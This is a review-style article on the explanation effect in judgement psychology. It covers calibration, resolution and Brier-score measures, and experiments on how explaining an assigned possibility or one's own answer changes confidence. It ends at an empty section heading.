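# The self-explanation effect in judgement: how explaining an answer changes confidence in it

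## Confidence, accuracy and two ways of explaining

The explanation effect is a rise in a person's confidence that something is true, caused by explaining why it is or might be true. To test for it, psychologists ask some people to explain an answer or outcome and then rate how likely it is, and compare their ratings with those of people who explained nothing. People can explain both true and false claims, so confidence gained from explaining alone may have little to do with whether a claim is true.

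Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked paid volunteers in Oregon two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Some volunteers had to choose an answer, write the best reason they could think of for it, and then give the probability that they were right, from .5 (a pure guess) to 1.0 (certainty). Suppose one of them picks India, writes that the word sounds like the name of an Indian people, and puts .7. This is wrong, since the Sabines lived in central Italy. The claim at issue is that writing the reason made the .7 higher than it would otherwise have been, and that this happens with wrong answers as well as right ones.

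Nobody can observe that difference directly by asking one person the same question twice, because the first rating would influence the second. Koriat and colleagues had each volunteer answer 30 questions without giving reasons and then another 30 while giving reasons, and rotated the question sets so that neither half was easier. In *Beyond the Bubble*, Hardy, Kostal and colleagues (2026) compared separate groups. After 298 university students read a geology text, a random half explained each answer before rating it, and the rest rated their answers without explaining them.

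A higher confidence rating can be justified. A volunteer who chose Rome and then looks for a reason may remember the legend of the Sabine women, which ought to make them more confident. Whether explaining does harm depends on how confidence ratings compare with the accuracy of the answers, and there is more than one way to compare them.

### Measuring confidence against accuracy

Confidence is the likelihood that a person or language model assigns to an answer being correct. It can be a probability, as in the Oregon experiment, or a rating on a scale, such as the one from 1 ("not at all confident") to 5 ("extremely confident") that Hardy and colleagues used.

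Calibration is the match between the probabilities people state and the share of their answers that are correct. If a person marks twenty answers .75 and fifteen of them are right, calibration at that level is perfect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, told their participants that a stated probability of .5 should mean the same thing every time, just as a thermometer reading of 32°F does. Calibration describes a set of answers, so one wrong answer at .9 is little evidence that a person is poorly calibrated.

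Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the proportion of correct answers, when the result is positive. Someone who gives ten answers at 80% confidence and gets six right is overconfident by 20 points. Most people are overconfident on moderately difficult questions. In earlier work summarized by Koriat and colleagues, people were typically right on only about 75% of the answers they rated at 90%, and wrong on about a fifth of the answers they called certain, even though they had been willing to bet money on them. To test whether participants were misreading the probability scale, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave about half of their 71 participants three typed pages on what the numbers mean. This made no detectable difference, and all but five of the 71 were overconfident, by 10 points on average. So if explaining an answer does raise confidence, it usually raises ratings that were already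 too high.

Resolution, also called discrimination accuracy or relative accuracy (Koriat, 2012), is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. In the earlier example of ten answers, six right and four wrong, a person who says 80% every time has no resolution, because the ratings don't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. A person who says 90% for the six right answers and 60% for the others has the highest possible resolution. Among the 298 geology students, each one-point increase in confidence on the five-point scale, relative to the student's own average, went with 1.73 times the odds of a correct answer, so the students could tell to some extent when they were right. Hardy and colleagues could not calculate calibration or overconfidence, because a 4 out of 5 does not correspond to a particular probability. The same limit applies to every study that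 uses this kind of scale.

Calibration can be good when resolution is bad, and vice versa. Someone who gets six answers in ten right and says 60% every time has perfect calibration and no resolution. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) illustrates the opposite case with a deliberately absurd stock analyst, who states an even number of tenths before every rise in the Dow Jones average and an odd number otherwise. These forecasts perfectly separate rises from other outcomes, but they are useless as probabilities because the analyst may say 20% before a rise and 90% before a fall.

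If writing down a reason raised confidence by ten points for right and wrong answers alike, resolution would stay the same (as long as no rating was capped at 100%) and the gap between mean confidence and accuracy would shift by ten points. If it raised confidence in right answers and lowered it in wrong ones, resolution would improve, but mean confidence might not change. A researcher who looked only at mean confidence would then wrongly conclude that explaining had no effect.

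Mean overconfidence can mislead in a similar way. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's long instructions described two imaginary people, Paul and Baruch, who each answer 100 questions and use each probability equally often.

| Stated probability | Answers each | Paul: correct | Baruch: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| .6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| .7 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| .75 | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| .9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
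| 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 72 |

Paul and Baruch both get 72% right with a mean confidence of .72, so neither is overconfident overall. But Paul's accuracy matches his confidence at every level. Baruch is underconfident when he says .5 and overconfident when he says 1.0, and these errors cancel in the average.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, puts calibration and resolution into one number:

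Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is correct, and yᵢ is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A correct answer at 80% adds .04 to the sum and a wrong one adds .64, so ten answers at 80% with six correct score .28. If explaining raised all ten ratings to 90% and six answers were still correct, the score would worsen to .33.

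In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score equals a calibration term, minus a resolution term, plus a term that depends only on the share of answers that are correct. Siegert explains these parts plainly in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. Each of a person's ratings is first replaced with the actual share correct at that level, so every .9 becomes .75 if 75% of those answers were right. The calibration term is the amount by which this improves the score, and it is zero for perfect calibration. The corrected ratings are then compared with a flat guess that rates every answer at the overall share correct. The resolution term is the amount by which the corrected ratings beat the flat guess. The remaining term is the flat guess's own score. Forecasters call it uncertainty, because it depends on the weather, and Koriat and colleagues call it knowledge, which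 suits a quiz better.

By this arithmetic Paul scores .167 and Baruch .209. Baruch would have done slightly better, at .202, by writing .72 beside every answer. The same was true of the real volunteers in Oregon. In the first of the 1980 experiments, when they answered in the ordinary way, they scored .246 (calibration .022, resolution .009, knowledge .233). They would have done better by writing .63 beside every answer, and someone who flipped a coin for each answer and always wrote .5 would have scored .25.

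The same volunteers then answered ten more questions, this time listing reasons for and against both options before they chose. The calibration term fell from .022 to .005, a statistically significant change and good evidence that calibration improved. Resolution doubled from .009 to .018, but this change was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the volunteers got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Koriat and colleagues pooled everyone's answers to compute these measures because they are very unstable when based on only a few answers, such as the ten each volunteer gave in each condition.

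### Assigned possibilities and chosen answers

Researchers have used two different tasks to study how explaining affects confidence. In one, the experimenter chooses what participants explain. Some participants might explain why the home team could win on Saturday and then estimate the chance that it will, while others give the estimate without explaining anything. The home team's win is an assigned possibility, because the participants did not choose it and may not think it likely. People who explain a hypothetical outcome usually then rate it as more likely, a result Edward Hirt and a co-author call the explanation bias. Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), reached the same conclusion across many such experiments.

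In the other task, people choose an answer first and then explain it, as with the Sabines. Some direct tests of this task have found that explaining raises confidence, others that it lowers it, and others that it makes no difference.

Explaining an event is easy to confuse with explaining one's own answer. Tešić and Hahn, for instance, cite Koehler's review among others for the general statement that explaining an event increases confidence in it. That is a fair summary of a large literature, but it doesn't follow that explaining one's own answer has the same effect.

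One reason the two tasks differ is that they add different amounts to what people would have thought anyway. Without being asked to explain a home win, a participant may never consider how the home team could win, so the request gives them a new idea. A person who has just picked an answer probably already has a reason for it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that when people are asked how sure they are, they already do roughly what the explanation task requires, which is to come up with a reason for the chosen answer or against the rejected one. If that is right, writing the explanation adds little, because the control group in an own-answer experiment is already doing a silent version of the task.

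The two methods also differ in what the experimenter can randomise. When the experimenter assigns the possibility, a coin toss can decide which outcome each participant explains. Participants' knowledge then has no connection with what they explain, so a difference in the ratings must come from the explaining. When people explain answers they chose, the experimenter can randomise only whether they explain, because what they explain depends on what they know. Hardy and colleagues warn of a problem like this in their students' written reasons. Students whose reasons drew on the concepts in the text were surer and more often right than students who admitted to guessing. But students who understood the text may have been more likely to give such reasons, to be sure and to be right, so these correlations can't show that explaining raised confidence or accuracy.

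Choosing an answer, rather than being assigned one, may also change how explaining it affects confidence, possibly in opposite ways. People may want to defend an answer they chose, which could raise their confidence. But someone who says "India" and then can't think of a good reason for it has some reason to doubt the answer, whereas failing to explain a stranger's suggestion would be less surprising. Evidence from chosen answers is needed to tell which effect is stronger, and that may vary from case to case.

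### The other "self-explanation effect"

In education research, the "self-explanation effect" already refers to something else, the finding that students learn more when they explain material to themselves. The name goes back to *Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989), in which eight students talked aloud while studying worked examples in mechanics. Such examples tend to leave out the reasons for each step, such as why the knot where three strings meet is treated as "the body". The four students who later did best on the problems got 82% correct and had produced 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 46% and 2.8 for the other four. Because the students chose how much to explain, the study could not show that explaining caused the learning. So in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues prompted 14 eighth-graders to explain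 each sentence of a passage on the circulation of the blood, while ten others read it twice. The prompted group improved more from pre-test to post-test. In *Allow Me to Explain* (2024), Modrek and Lombrozo found that pupils who explained more, or better, later scored higher on standardised maths and English tests, even after allowing for their earlier scores, though this evidence is again correlational.

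This learning benefit concerns what people come to know, while the explanation effect concerns how sure they are, and the two can suggest opposite predictions about the same task. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed people drawings of two kinds of alien robot and asked some of them to explain why each robot might be of its kind. An easy rule about body shape fitted three quarters of the robots, and a subtler one about the feet fitted all of them. Williams and Lombrozo pointed out that if explaining strengthens belief in whatever one explains, as Koehler's review suggests, the explainers might get stuck on the easy rule. Instead, explaining helped people find the subtler rule more than describing the robots, thinking aloud or studying them freely did.

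## Explaining a possibility chosen by the experimenter

In the experiments that established the explanation effect, an experimenter picked an outcome and participants wrote down why it might happen. They then rated it as more likely than they otherwise would have, even when they knew that someone had made it up. Most of these experiments gave participants nothing to discover, whereas the robots in Williams and Lombrozo's drawings followed a subtler rule that explaining helped people find.

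### Outcomes that may never happen

Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz published the first of these experiments in 1977. Their participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained why an event might have happened later in a patient's life, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps, the American overseas volunteer programme. The participants knew that the event was hypothetical, but according to Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, those who had explained an event still thought it more likely to happen. One of these events is bleak and the other hopeful, so the result can't be due to people feeling gloomier about a patient they have spent longer thinking about.

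Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an outcome, without explaining it, is enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of its wins and losses did not change.

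In both experiments, some students had to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. So imagining an outcome may cause most of the effect that later writers credit to explaining it. Or perhaps nobody can imagine Carter winning without thinking of some reason why he would, in which case all of the students were explaining to some degree. Each experiment also had fewer than a hundred students, so Carroll could easily have missed a modest extra effect of writing the reasons down.

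Sherman, Skov, Hervitz and Stock (1981) had participants explain their own hypothetical success or failure on an anagram task they had yet to do. Participants who explained a success then thought success more likely, and Hirt and Markman list this among the experiments in which explaining affected later behaviour as well as expectations. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found a similar effect when people imagined an event. According to Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them, and homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

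Predictions about oneself are an awkward case because a person can help make them true. Someone who explains a future success and then tries harder at the anagrams may be right to be more confident. Explaining an answer about the past, such as where the Sabines lived, cannot affect whether it is correct.

### Evidence that the experimenters had invented

People who explain a hypothetical event do not start out believing in it. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, by contrast, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people evidence, had them explain it, and then discredited it.

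Sixty Stanford undergraduates looked for a relationship between a firefighter's attitude to risk and success in the job. Each read about two firefighters, one successful and one a failure, and saw how both had answered five dilemmas that offered a risky and a cautious option. For half the students the successful firefighter was the one who took risks, and for the other half it was the cautious one. Every student then wrote a one-page explanation of the relationship. Many explanations contrasted a brave firefighter who saves people from a burning building with a timid one who stands by, or a careful firefighter who weighs the danger with a reckless one who puts lives at risk.

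Two thirds of the students then read a debriefing. The experimenters wrote that chance had decided which relationship each student saw, that they had made up information to fit it, and that they did not know the true relationship. They urged the students to ignore the made-up information and answer the remaining questions from their own beliefs. Ten more students, the controls, saw no relationship and explained nothing.

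For one of those questions, the students estimated the percentage of risky choices they would expect from successful firefighters and from failures. Among students who got no debriefing, those who had explained why risk-takers succeed expected successful firefighters to choose the risky option 52 percentage points more often than failures. Those who had explained the opposite expected them to choose it 14 points less often. Among debriefed students, the figures were 36 points more often and 1 point less often. The controls expected successful firefighters to choose it 26 points more often. The two debriefed groups still differed by 37 points, although both knew that their evidence was worthless.

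Anderson and colleagues concluded that the students' theories had survived "virtually intact", because the drop after the debriefing was not statistically significant. That seems too strong. The gap on this question fell from 66 points to 37, and with only ten or twenty students in each group, a moderate drop was unlikely to reach statistical significance.

Every student except the controls had written an explanation, so the experiment also could not show that explaining made the beliefs persist. A second experiment tested this with 60 new students in six groups of ten. Each read one of the two pairs of case files. Some explained the relationship and then got a debriefing, some got the debriefing without explaining anything, and the rest did neither. This time the experimenters told the debriefed students that both case files were entirely fictitious. The students predicted how often successful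 and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas. The table gives the prediction for successful firefighters minus the prediction for unsuccessful ones, in percentage points.

| Group | Files in which risk-takers succeed | Files in which cautious people succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debriefing, no explanation | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Explanation, then debriefing | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
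| Debriefing, no explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

The debriefing cut the gap by more than half among students who had explained nothing, but by only about a sixth among students who had explained the relationship first. This difference was statistically significant when Anderson and colleagues combined their three measures of belief, but not for one of the three alone, the question about overall percentages of risky choices. Even the students who wrote no explanation kept part of the belief, perhaps because people often explain things to themselves without being asked.

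Every group that explained the relationship was later debriefed. The second experiment therefore shows that explaining helps a belief persist after its evidence is discredited, but it does not show how much explaining strengthens a belief while the evidence still stands.

### Why random assignment matters here

The students surely already had opinions about firefighters. Because each student was randomly assigned a relationship to explain, the two groups should have had similar numbers of students who thought boldness helps and students who thought caution does, apart from chance imbalances that the statistical tests allow for. The controls, who mildly believed that risk-takers do better, show roughly where the students started. After debriefing, the two explaining groups ended up on opposite sides of the controls, whereas better knowledge or an earlier belief would have moved both groups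 in the same direction.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that a student who keeps believing that caution helps may have good grounds, since the case files could have prompted the student to think of a real mechanism or remember something true about fires that the debriefing did not address. But the true relationship can't be both more positive and more negative than students would otherwise have thought. Chance decided which reasons students looked for, so the direction in which their beliefs shifted is not evidence of the true relationship.

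In interviews afterwards, all the students could describe the debriefing accurately and none voiced any suspicion of it, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the effect. They thought that the relationship they had examined happened to be the right one. Several worried on the experimenters' behalf about students in the opposite condition, and one predicted that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

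Another possibility is that the students wanted to look consistent, because they had marked the relationship they saw on a scale before the debriefing. Anderson and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the scale asked only about the two firefighters in the files, and partly because an earlier experiment with the same materials had found that beliefs persisted without any such scale.

Beliefs can also outlast a debriefing when nobody has asked for an explanation. In 1975 Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave people false feedback on how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters then told participants that the feedback was false. Participants understood this, but the feedback still influenced how they rated their own ability. Explaining seems to strengthen a tendency that exists without it. Its effect can also last. In 1983 Anderson found that people were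 still more confident in social theories a week after explaining them.

The kind of explanation students wrote may also matter. Some gave a general reason why risk-taking or caution would help a firefighter, while others only restated that the more successful firefighter had made more risky, or more cautious, choices. In the first firefighter experiment, students who gave a general reason held on to their belief more firmly after the debriefing, which makes sense, because a general reason still applies even if the two firefighters never existed. In the second experiment, the correlation was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The experimenters did not assign students to either kind of explanation, so those who found the relationship plausible from the start may have found it easier to think of a general reason.

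### Koehler's review and the replications

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed experiments in which people explain or imagine a possibility. Koehler concluded that both tasks leave people more confident that the possibility is true, at the expense of alternatives that remain viable. Koehler proposed that this happens because people treat the possibility as true while they work on it. Koehler also discussed why such experiments need a control group that explains nothing. Without one, researchers can compare people who imagined Carter winning with people who imagined Ford winning, but they can't tell whether both groups' confidence changed, or by how much.

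Hirt and Markman included such a group when they repeated the firefighter experiment with 307 Indiana University students, using materials that Anderson had given them. They also removed the slant from the evidence. Every student read the same case files, in which each firefighter had made two risky and two cautious choices, so the files supported no relationship between risk-taking and success. Students then rated the relationship on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), where 7 meant no relationship. Those who had first explained why risk-taking might lead to failure gave an average rating of 5.87, those who had done maths problems instead gave 8.24, and those who had explained why risk-taking might lead to success gave 10.12. This is the cleanest evidence for the effect among these studies, because the groups differed only in the task they were given after reading.

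In one group, explaining a possibility did not shift students' judgements towards it. These students explained why there might be *no* relationship, and they averaged 8.10, almost the same as the controls, when a shift would have brought them closer to 7. Perhaps it is harder to think of a story for why two things are unrelated.

In a second experiment, 548 students predicted the result of a game between two fictional high school football teams, Norwood and Medway. Explaining a convincing win for one team moved predictions towards that team. Students who explained a close win leaned slightly the same way, but their predictions did not differ significantly from those of students who explained nothing. In both experiments, asking people to explain a second, different outcome removed the effect.

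The published test statistics allow rough estimates of effect sizes. Explaining a convincing win shifted predictions by about 0.7 of a standard deviation for Medway and 0.4 for Norwood, compared with explaining nothing. In the Indiana firefighter experiment, explaining a positive or a negative relationship shifted beliefs by about 0.9. In the 1980 experiment, the beliefs of students who explained before the debriefing remained stronger than those of students who did not, by about 0.9 of a standard deviation, but with so few students the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.5. These are medium to large effects by the usual conventions, but the estimates are probably somewhat too high, because small experiments tend to reach significance and get published when chance has exaggerated the result.

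The null results these researchers report show limits of the effect more than they contradict it. Still, the evidence comes from a fairly small group of researchers, and most of the participants were American undergraduates. Lepper and Ross worked on both the 1977 and the 1980 experiments, and Hirt worked on all of those about an upcoming football game. More recent British research supports a related claim. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, found that *receiving* an explanation raises people's confidence in a claim. Part of that rise came from seeing the explainer as more reliable, which can't happen when people write the explanation themselves.

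### People who know the subject or have taken a side

Sherman, Zehner, Johnson and Hirt (1983) gave participants facts about two football teams and asked some of them to form an impression of the game and others to memorise the facts for a later test. The participants then explained a win for one of the teams. Those who had memorised the facts shifted their predictions towards that team, but those who had formed an impression hardly did, even though explaining had biased what they remembered.

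Hirt and Sherman (1985) then showed that this protection held only for people who knew a lot about football, had formed an impression beforehand, and had facts that fitted easily with what they already knew. Knowing a subject well was therefore not enough to prevent the effect, and a knowledgeable person also seems to need an opinion before starting to explain.

Markman and Hirt (2002), in *Social Prediction and the "Allegiance Bias"*, studied people who already had an opinion. They recruited 150 University of Wisconsin students, including fans of Notre Dame's college football team, fans of the University of Miami's, and students who supported neither. The students read statistics about a coming game between the two teams, imagined that one team had won, and wrote down what might explain its victory. The instructions reminded them that the game had not yet been played. The table gives their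 average predictions on a scale from 1 (Miami will very probably win) to 13 (Notre Dame will very probably win).

| Students | Explained a Notre Dame win | Explained nothing | Explained a Miami win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notre Dame fans | 9.71 | 8.68 | 9.13 |
| Fans of neither team | 9.27 | 7.50 | 6.06 |
| Miami fans | 6.00 | 6.38 | 5.94 |

Among students who supported neither team, those who explained a Notre Dame win predicted, on average, that Notre Dame would win by about six points, and those who explained a Miami win predicted that Miami would win by about three. Fans predicted a win for their own team whichever outcome they explained, and none of the differences within either group of fans was statistically significant. Their explanations were weaker and more hedged when they had to explain a win for the rival. Of the 37 fans who did so, ten added, without being asked, reasons why their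 own team would win after all.

One bias helped the fans resist another, so their resistance is hardly a sign of good judgement. It does show that the effect is strongest when people have no settled view that competes with the explanation.

### From an assigned outcome to one's own answer

How much harm a rise in confidence does depends partly on who chose the possibility. Suppose that students would ordinarily give Carter a 60% chance of winning, and that explaining a candidate's victory raises their estimate of that candidate's chances by ten points. Carter won, so students who explained a Carter victory would give him a 70% chance and have a Brier score of .09, while those who explained a Ford victory would give Carter a 50% chance and have a score of .25. The average is .17, slightly worse than the .16 they would have scored without explaining. In general, a shift of size δ in a direction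 decided by a coin toss adds δ² to the average score.

If explaining raised confidence in people's own answers by the same amount, the shift would always be upwards, and the average score would change by 2δ × (mean confidence − proportion correct) + δ². For people who are overconfident by ten points, a further ten-point rise would worsen the score by .03, three times as much as in the election example. For underconfident people, a rise could improve the score. The experiments with assigned possibilities can't show which of these happens, or whether confidence in one's own answer rises at all.

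Two results hint that explaining one's own answer changes confidence in it less than explaining an assigned possibility changes judgements of that possibility. Hirt and Markman asked students how confident they were in the estimates they had just given, which is closer to rating one's own answer than judging the assigned possibility is. Explaining moved the estimates a long way but made no detectable difference to confidence in them. Markman and Hirt found the same in their football study. The parallel is loose, though, because these students had explained the possibility they were given, not the estimate they ended up with.

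The fans who explained a win for their own team are a closer match, because they were explaining something they already expected or at least hoped for. Notre Dame fans who did this scored about one point higher on the 13-point scale than Notre Dame fans who explained nothing, and the corresponding shift towards Miami among Miami fans was less than half a point. With around 16 fans in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish a shift of that size from no shift.

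## Explaining one's own answer

Explaining an assigned possibility tends to make it seem more likely, but people who explain an answer they chose themselves usually stay about as confident in it or become slightly less confident. This difference is easy to miss because studies of people's own answers have used very different tasks and prompts, and because some studies that later writers cite as evidence that confidence rises measured something else.

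### Reasons for and against an answer

Koriat and colleagues suspected that people are overconfident because, once they lean towards an answer, they give too little weight to the evidence against it. If so, writing that evidence down should make their confidence ratings more realistic. In the first of the 1980 experiments, 73 volunteers listed their reasons in a grid, with separate boxes for and against each option, and could enter anything from a known fact to a gut feeling. They rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7 before choosing an answer. Each question took about three minutes.

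This exercise cut overconfidence from .091 to .028. Mean confidence fell by 2.3 points, from .720 to .697, while the proportion of correct answers rose by 4 points, from .629 to .669. The rise in accuracy therefore accounted for more of the improvement than the fall in confidence, but it was not statistically significant, so its share is uncertain. People who list reasons before they choose can use them to pick a better answer, in which case their confidence in it is better justified.

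The volunteers always used the grid after ten ordinary questions, so the improvement might have come from practice, or from effort if all that writing made people take the questions more seriously. Koriat and colleagues tested both ideas in a second experiment, with 200 new volunteers and a task closer to explaining an answer in the everyday sense. The volunteers wrote only one or two reasons, after choosing an answer and before stating a probability. One group wrote the best supporting reason they could think of, either for the chosen answer or against the rejected one. Another group wrote the best contradicting reason, either against the chosen answer or for the rejected one. For someone who thinks the Sabines lived in India, the Roman legend of the Sabine women is a contradicting reason. The remaining volunteers wrote one reason of each kind.

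Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing. Mean confidence was .722 on the ordinary questions and .716 on the questions with a reason, and accuracy was .624 and .622. Judging by the published test statistic, a true rise in confidence of more than about one percentage point is unlikely. Of all the experiments on chosen answers, this one tests most directly whether arguing for an answer makes people surer of it. However, all the volunteers answered the ordinary questions first, so if people grow less confident during a long quiz, that could have hidden a small rise. Koriat and colleagues found no trends in calibration across the sets of ten questions within each half, but they did not check mean confidence.

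Writing a contradicting reason improved calibration, and the fall in the calibration term of the Brier score, from .015 to .009, was statistically significant. Psychologists often cite this result as evidence that people should think of reasons why they might be wrong, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Among volunteers who wrote one supporting and one contradicting reason, the calibration term fell by the same amount, from .012 to .006, but this fall was not statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues compared each group only with its own ordinary answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a contradicting reason works better alone than alongside a supporting one. Confidence fell by nine tenths of a point among volunteers who wrote contradicting reasons and by six tenths among those who wrote supporting reasons, and neither fall was significant.

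The volunteers found it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 who had to write contradicting reasons, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones. Koriat and colleagues left them out of the main analysis, though the improvement in calibration was still significant with them included. When volunteers wrote one reason of each kind, the contradicting reason often only qualified the supporting one, as in "but I may be misremembering". Perhaps they had already settled on an answer and had stopped looking for real objections. To check whether the order mattered, the researchers had another 44 people write a reason for each option before choosing. Their calibration did not improve either, though they could have chosen an answer in their heads first.

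Effort alone does not explain these results. If working harder improved calibration, writing a supporting reason should have helped too, and writing two reasons should have helped most.

Koriat and colleagues also used the grids from the first experiment to see which reasons go with high confidence. For each answer, they added up the strength ratings of the reasons in each box. The total for the chosen answer had a correlation of .56 with the stated probability (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and the total against the rejected answer had a correlation of .37. For contradicting reasons, the correlations were .03 and .00. Volunteers who had written down strong evidence against their answer were no less sure of it than those who had written none.

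That is odd if writing a contradicting reason makes people more realistic. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write contradicting reasons lowers confidence in all answers, while people still use their supporting reasons to decide how sure to be of one answer compared with another. But the second experiment found hardly any such general fall. The .56 should also be read with some caution, because volunteers could enter gut feelings as reasons and rated the strength of their reasons before stating a probability. Someone who already feels sure about Rome may rate a weak reason for it as strong, in which case confidence affects the rating rather than the reverse.

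### Later attempts to repeat the benefit

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff went on studying overconfidence for the US Navy at a branch of the research company Perceptronics. *The Psychology of Confidence*, the 1983 final report on that work, describes asking people why their answer might be wrong as the most effective way to restructure the task. But it also reports that when Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein asked one group to give reasons for and against their answers, the group did no better than people who gave no reasons.

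Psychologists also count Fischhoff and MacGregor's study of forecasts (1982) and a study by Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka (1992) among the studies that failed to reproduce the benefit. Fischhoff and MacGregor asked people to predict events in the coming month, such as elections and sports matches, and found them about as overconfident as people answering factual questions of similar difficulty.

These failures are less surprising given how small some of the original effects were. The large improvement in 1980 came from volunteers who filled in the whole grid, and giving a single reason after choosing an answer helped much less. An improvement of a few thousandths in the calibration term can easily appear by chance in one sample or be missed in another.

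### Shifts in the judgement itself

*Knowing What You'll Do* (Wilson and LaFleur, 1995) reports three studies in which college students predicted whether they would act in friendly or unfriendly ways towards an acquaintance. Some of them first analysed the reasons why they would or would not do so. This made them more likely to say that they would perform the behaviour but did not change what they went on to do, so their predictions were less accurate. Later writers sometimes cite this result as a rise in confidence.

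Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, describe this as an increase in confidence that the behaviour would occur. That is right if "confidence" means how likely the behaviour seems. But Wilson and LaFleur also compared the students' confidence in their predictions with the accuracy of those predictions. They report that the students who analysed reasons were more overconfident because their accuracy had fallen and their confidence had not.

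The experimenters chose the behaviours, so the students' rising estimates look like the usual effect of explaining an assigned possibility. But like Hirt and Markman's students, these students were no more confident in their final estimates. Wilson and LaFleur found the strongest effects when the behaviour clashed with the student's feelings, such as an unfriendly act towards someone the student liked. In those cases the students were probably furthest from what they would have said unprompted.

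Sieck and colleagues found a similar shift in a different kind of judgement, though they did not measure confidence. Students read pairs of short stories and rated how sound each match was, from 1 to 5. In one story, a hawk gives a hunter some of her feathers, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at hawks again. In a good match, a small country sells computers to a neighbour that has attacked it, and wins a similar promise. A poor match also has a hunter and a bird, but the hunter shoots the bird with an arrow that carries the bird's own feathers.

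Students who wrote down the reasons for their rating before giving it rated the matches as sounder. In the first experiment, with 72 students, they gave an average rating of 3.8, compared with 3.4 for students who did a crossword instead. In the second, with 128 students, the averages were 3.7 and 3.4, and the difference was mostly in ratings of bad matches. Stories that shared only surface features with the original, such as birds, averaged about 3.5 with written reasons and 2.9 without, while ratings of true analogies hardly differed. In the first experiment, the students who gave reasons mentioned similarities about 46 times and differences about 7 times. Surface similarities, such as those between birds, are easier to put into words than a shared plot.

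Writing reasons may not be necessary to raise ratings. In the first experiment, students who only wrote down what they remembered of the hawk's story also gave higher ratings than the crossword group. Sieck and colleagues suggest that writing about a story makes what it shares with the paired story more prominent in memory. They also note that justifying can help; for example, Sieck and Yates (1997) found that asking people to justify a choice before making it can improve the choice.

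In both cases, the reasons came before the judgement or fed into it. People who write reasons before judging can reach a different judgement, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be more confident in it.

### Explaining an estimate to someone else

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, had people commit to a judgement and then explain it. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous an imaginary insect was, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the length of its legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on its back. After each estimate they rated their confidence by saying how far off they thought it was, and then saw the right answer. In the first experiment, with 144 participants, the features combined in a complicated way that people usually learn by remembering similar insects.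 In the second, with 110, each feature added a fixed amount of poison.

Each participant went through 250 insects. On 20 of these, chosen at random, participants in one group gave their estimate, explained it, and then rated their confidence. The explanation could not state the number, but it had to let another person reach the same estimate. The closer that person came to the participant's estimate, the better the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher.

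Participants were less confident in their estimates for the insects they explained than for the insects just before and after. In each experiment, they expected the explained estimates to be further off by about 0.2 of a standard deviation. The same people gave all of these ratings, and the insects they explained were chosen at random, so differences between people can't account for the fall. In the first experiment, the data were more than a thousand times as probable under a model in which the explainers' confidence varied between these trials as under one in which it stayed the same. However, Hoffmann and colleagues had no hypothesis about confidence in advance. A higher number on their scale also means *less* confidence, so the result is easy to misread. The working paper's title, *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use*, doesn't give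 the direction of the effect, but the abstract does.

Explaining did not change how accurate the estimates were, and the fall in confidence did not last. When participants later judged new insects without explaining, all the groups expected their estimates to be off by about the same amount. In the first experiment, another group stated on some trials how much each feature had contributed to their estimate. Their confidence did not fall, so putting a judgement into words was not enough to lower it. Writing instructions that a stranger could follow may be harder, and trying to do so may show people how little of their method they can state. Similarly, people rate their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain how it works.

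Wright and Wolff (2024) also found that people were less confident when asked to justify why answers to multiple-choice maths questions might be right or wrong. The prompts reduced overconfidence but did not improve accuracy, and confidence ratings were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. One would expect this pattern if people simply lowered all their ratings a little.

### Explaining exam answers

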